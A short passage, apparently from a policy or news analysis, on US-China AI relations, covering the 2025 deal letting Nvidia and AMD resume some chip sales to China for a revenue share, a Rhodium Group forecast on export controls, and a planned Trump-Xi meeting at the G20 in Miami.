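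None of these agreements, as reported, involves sharing AI capability. The closest thing to official sharing is chip sales, which Washington has treated mainly as business. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some advanced chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first asking for 20, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). The payment went to the US Treasury, and the deal did not require Chinese restraint in exchange for the chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, expects Washington to now take a course between bargaining with China over its controls and enforcing them strictly. Trump and Xi, who still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
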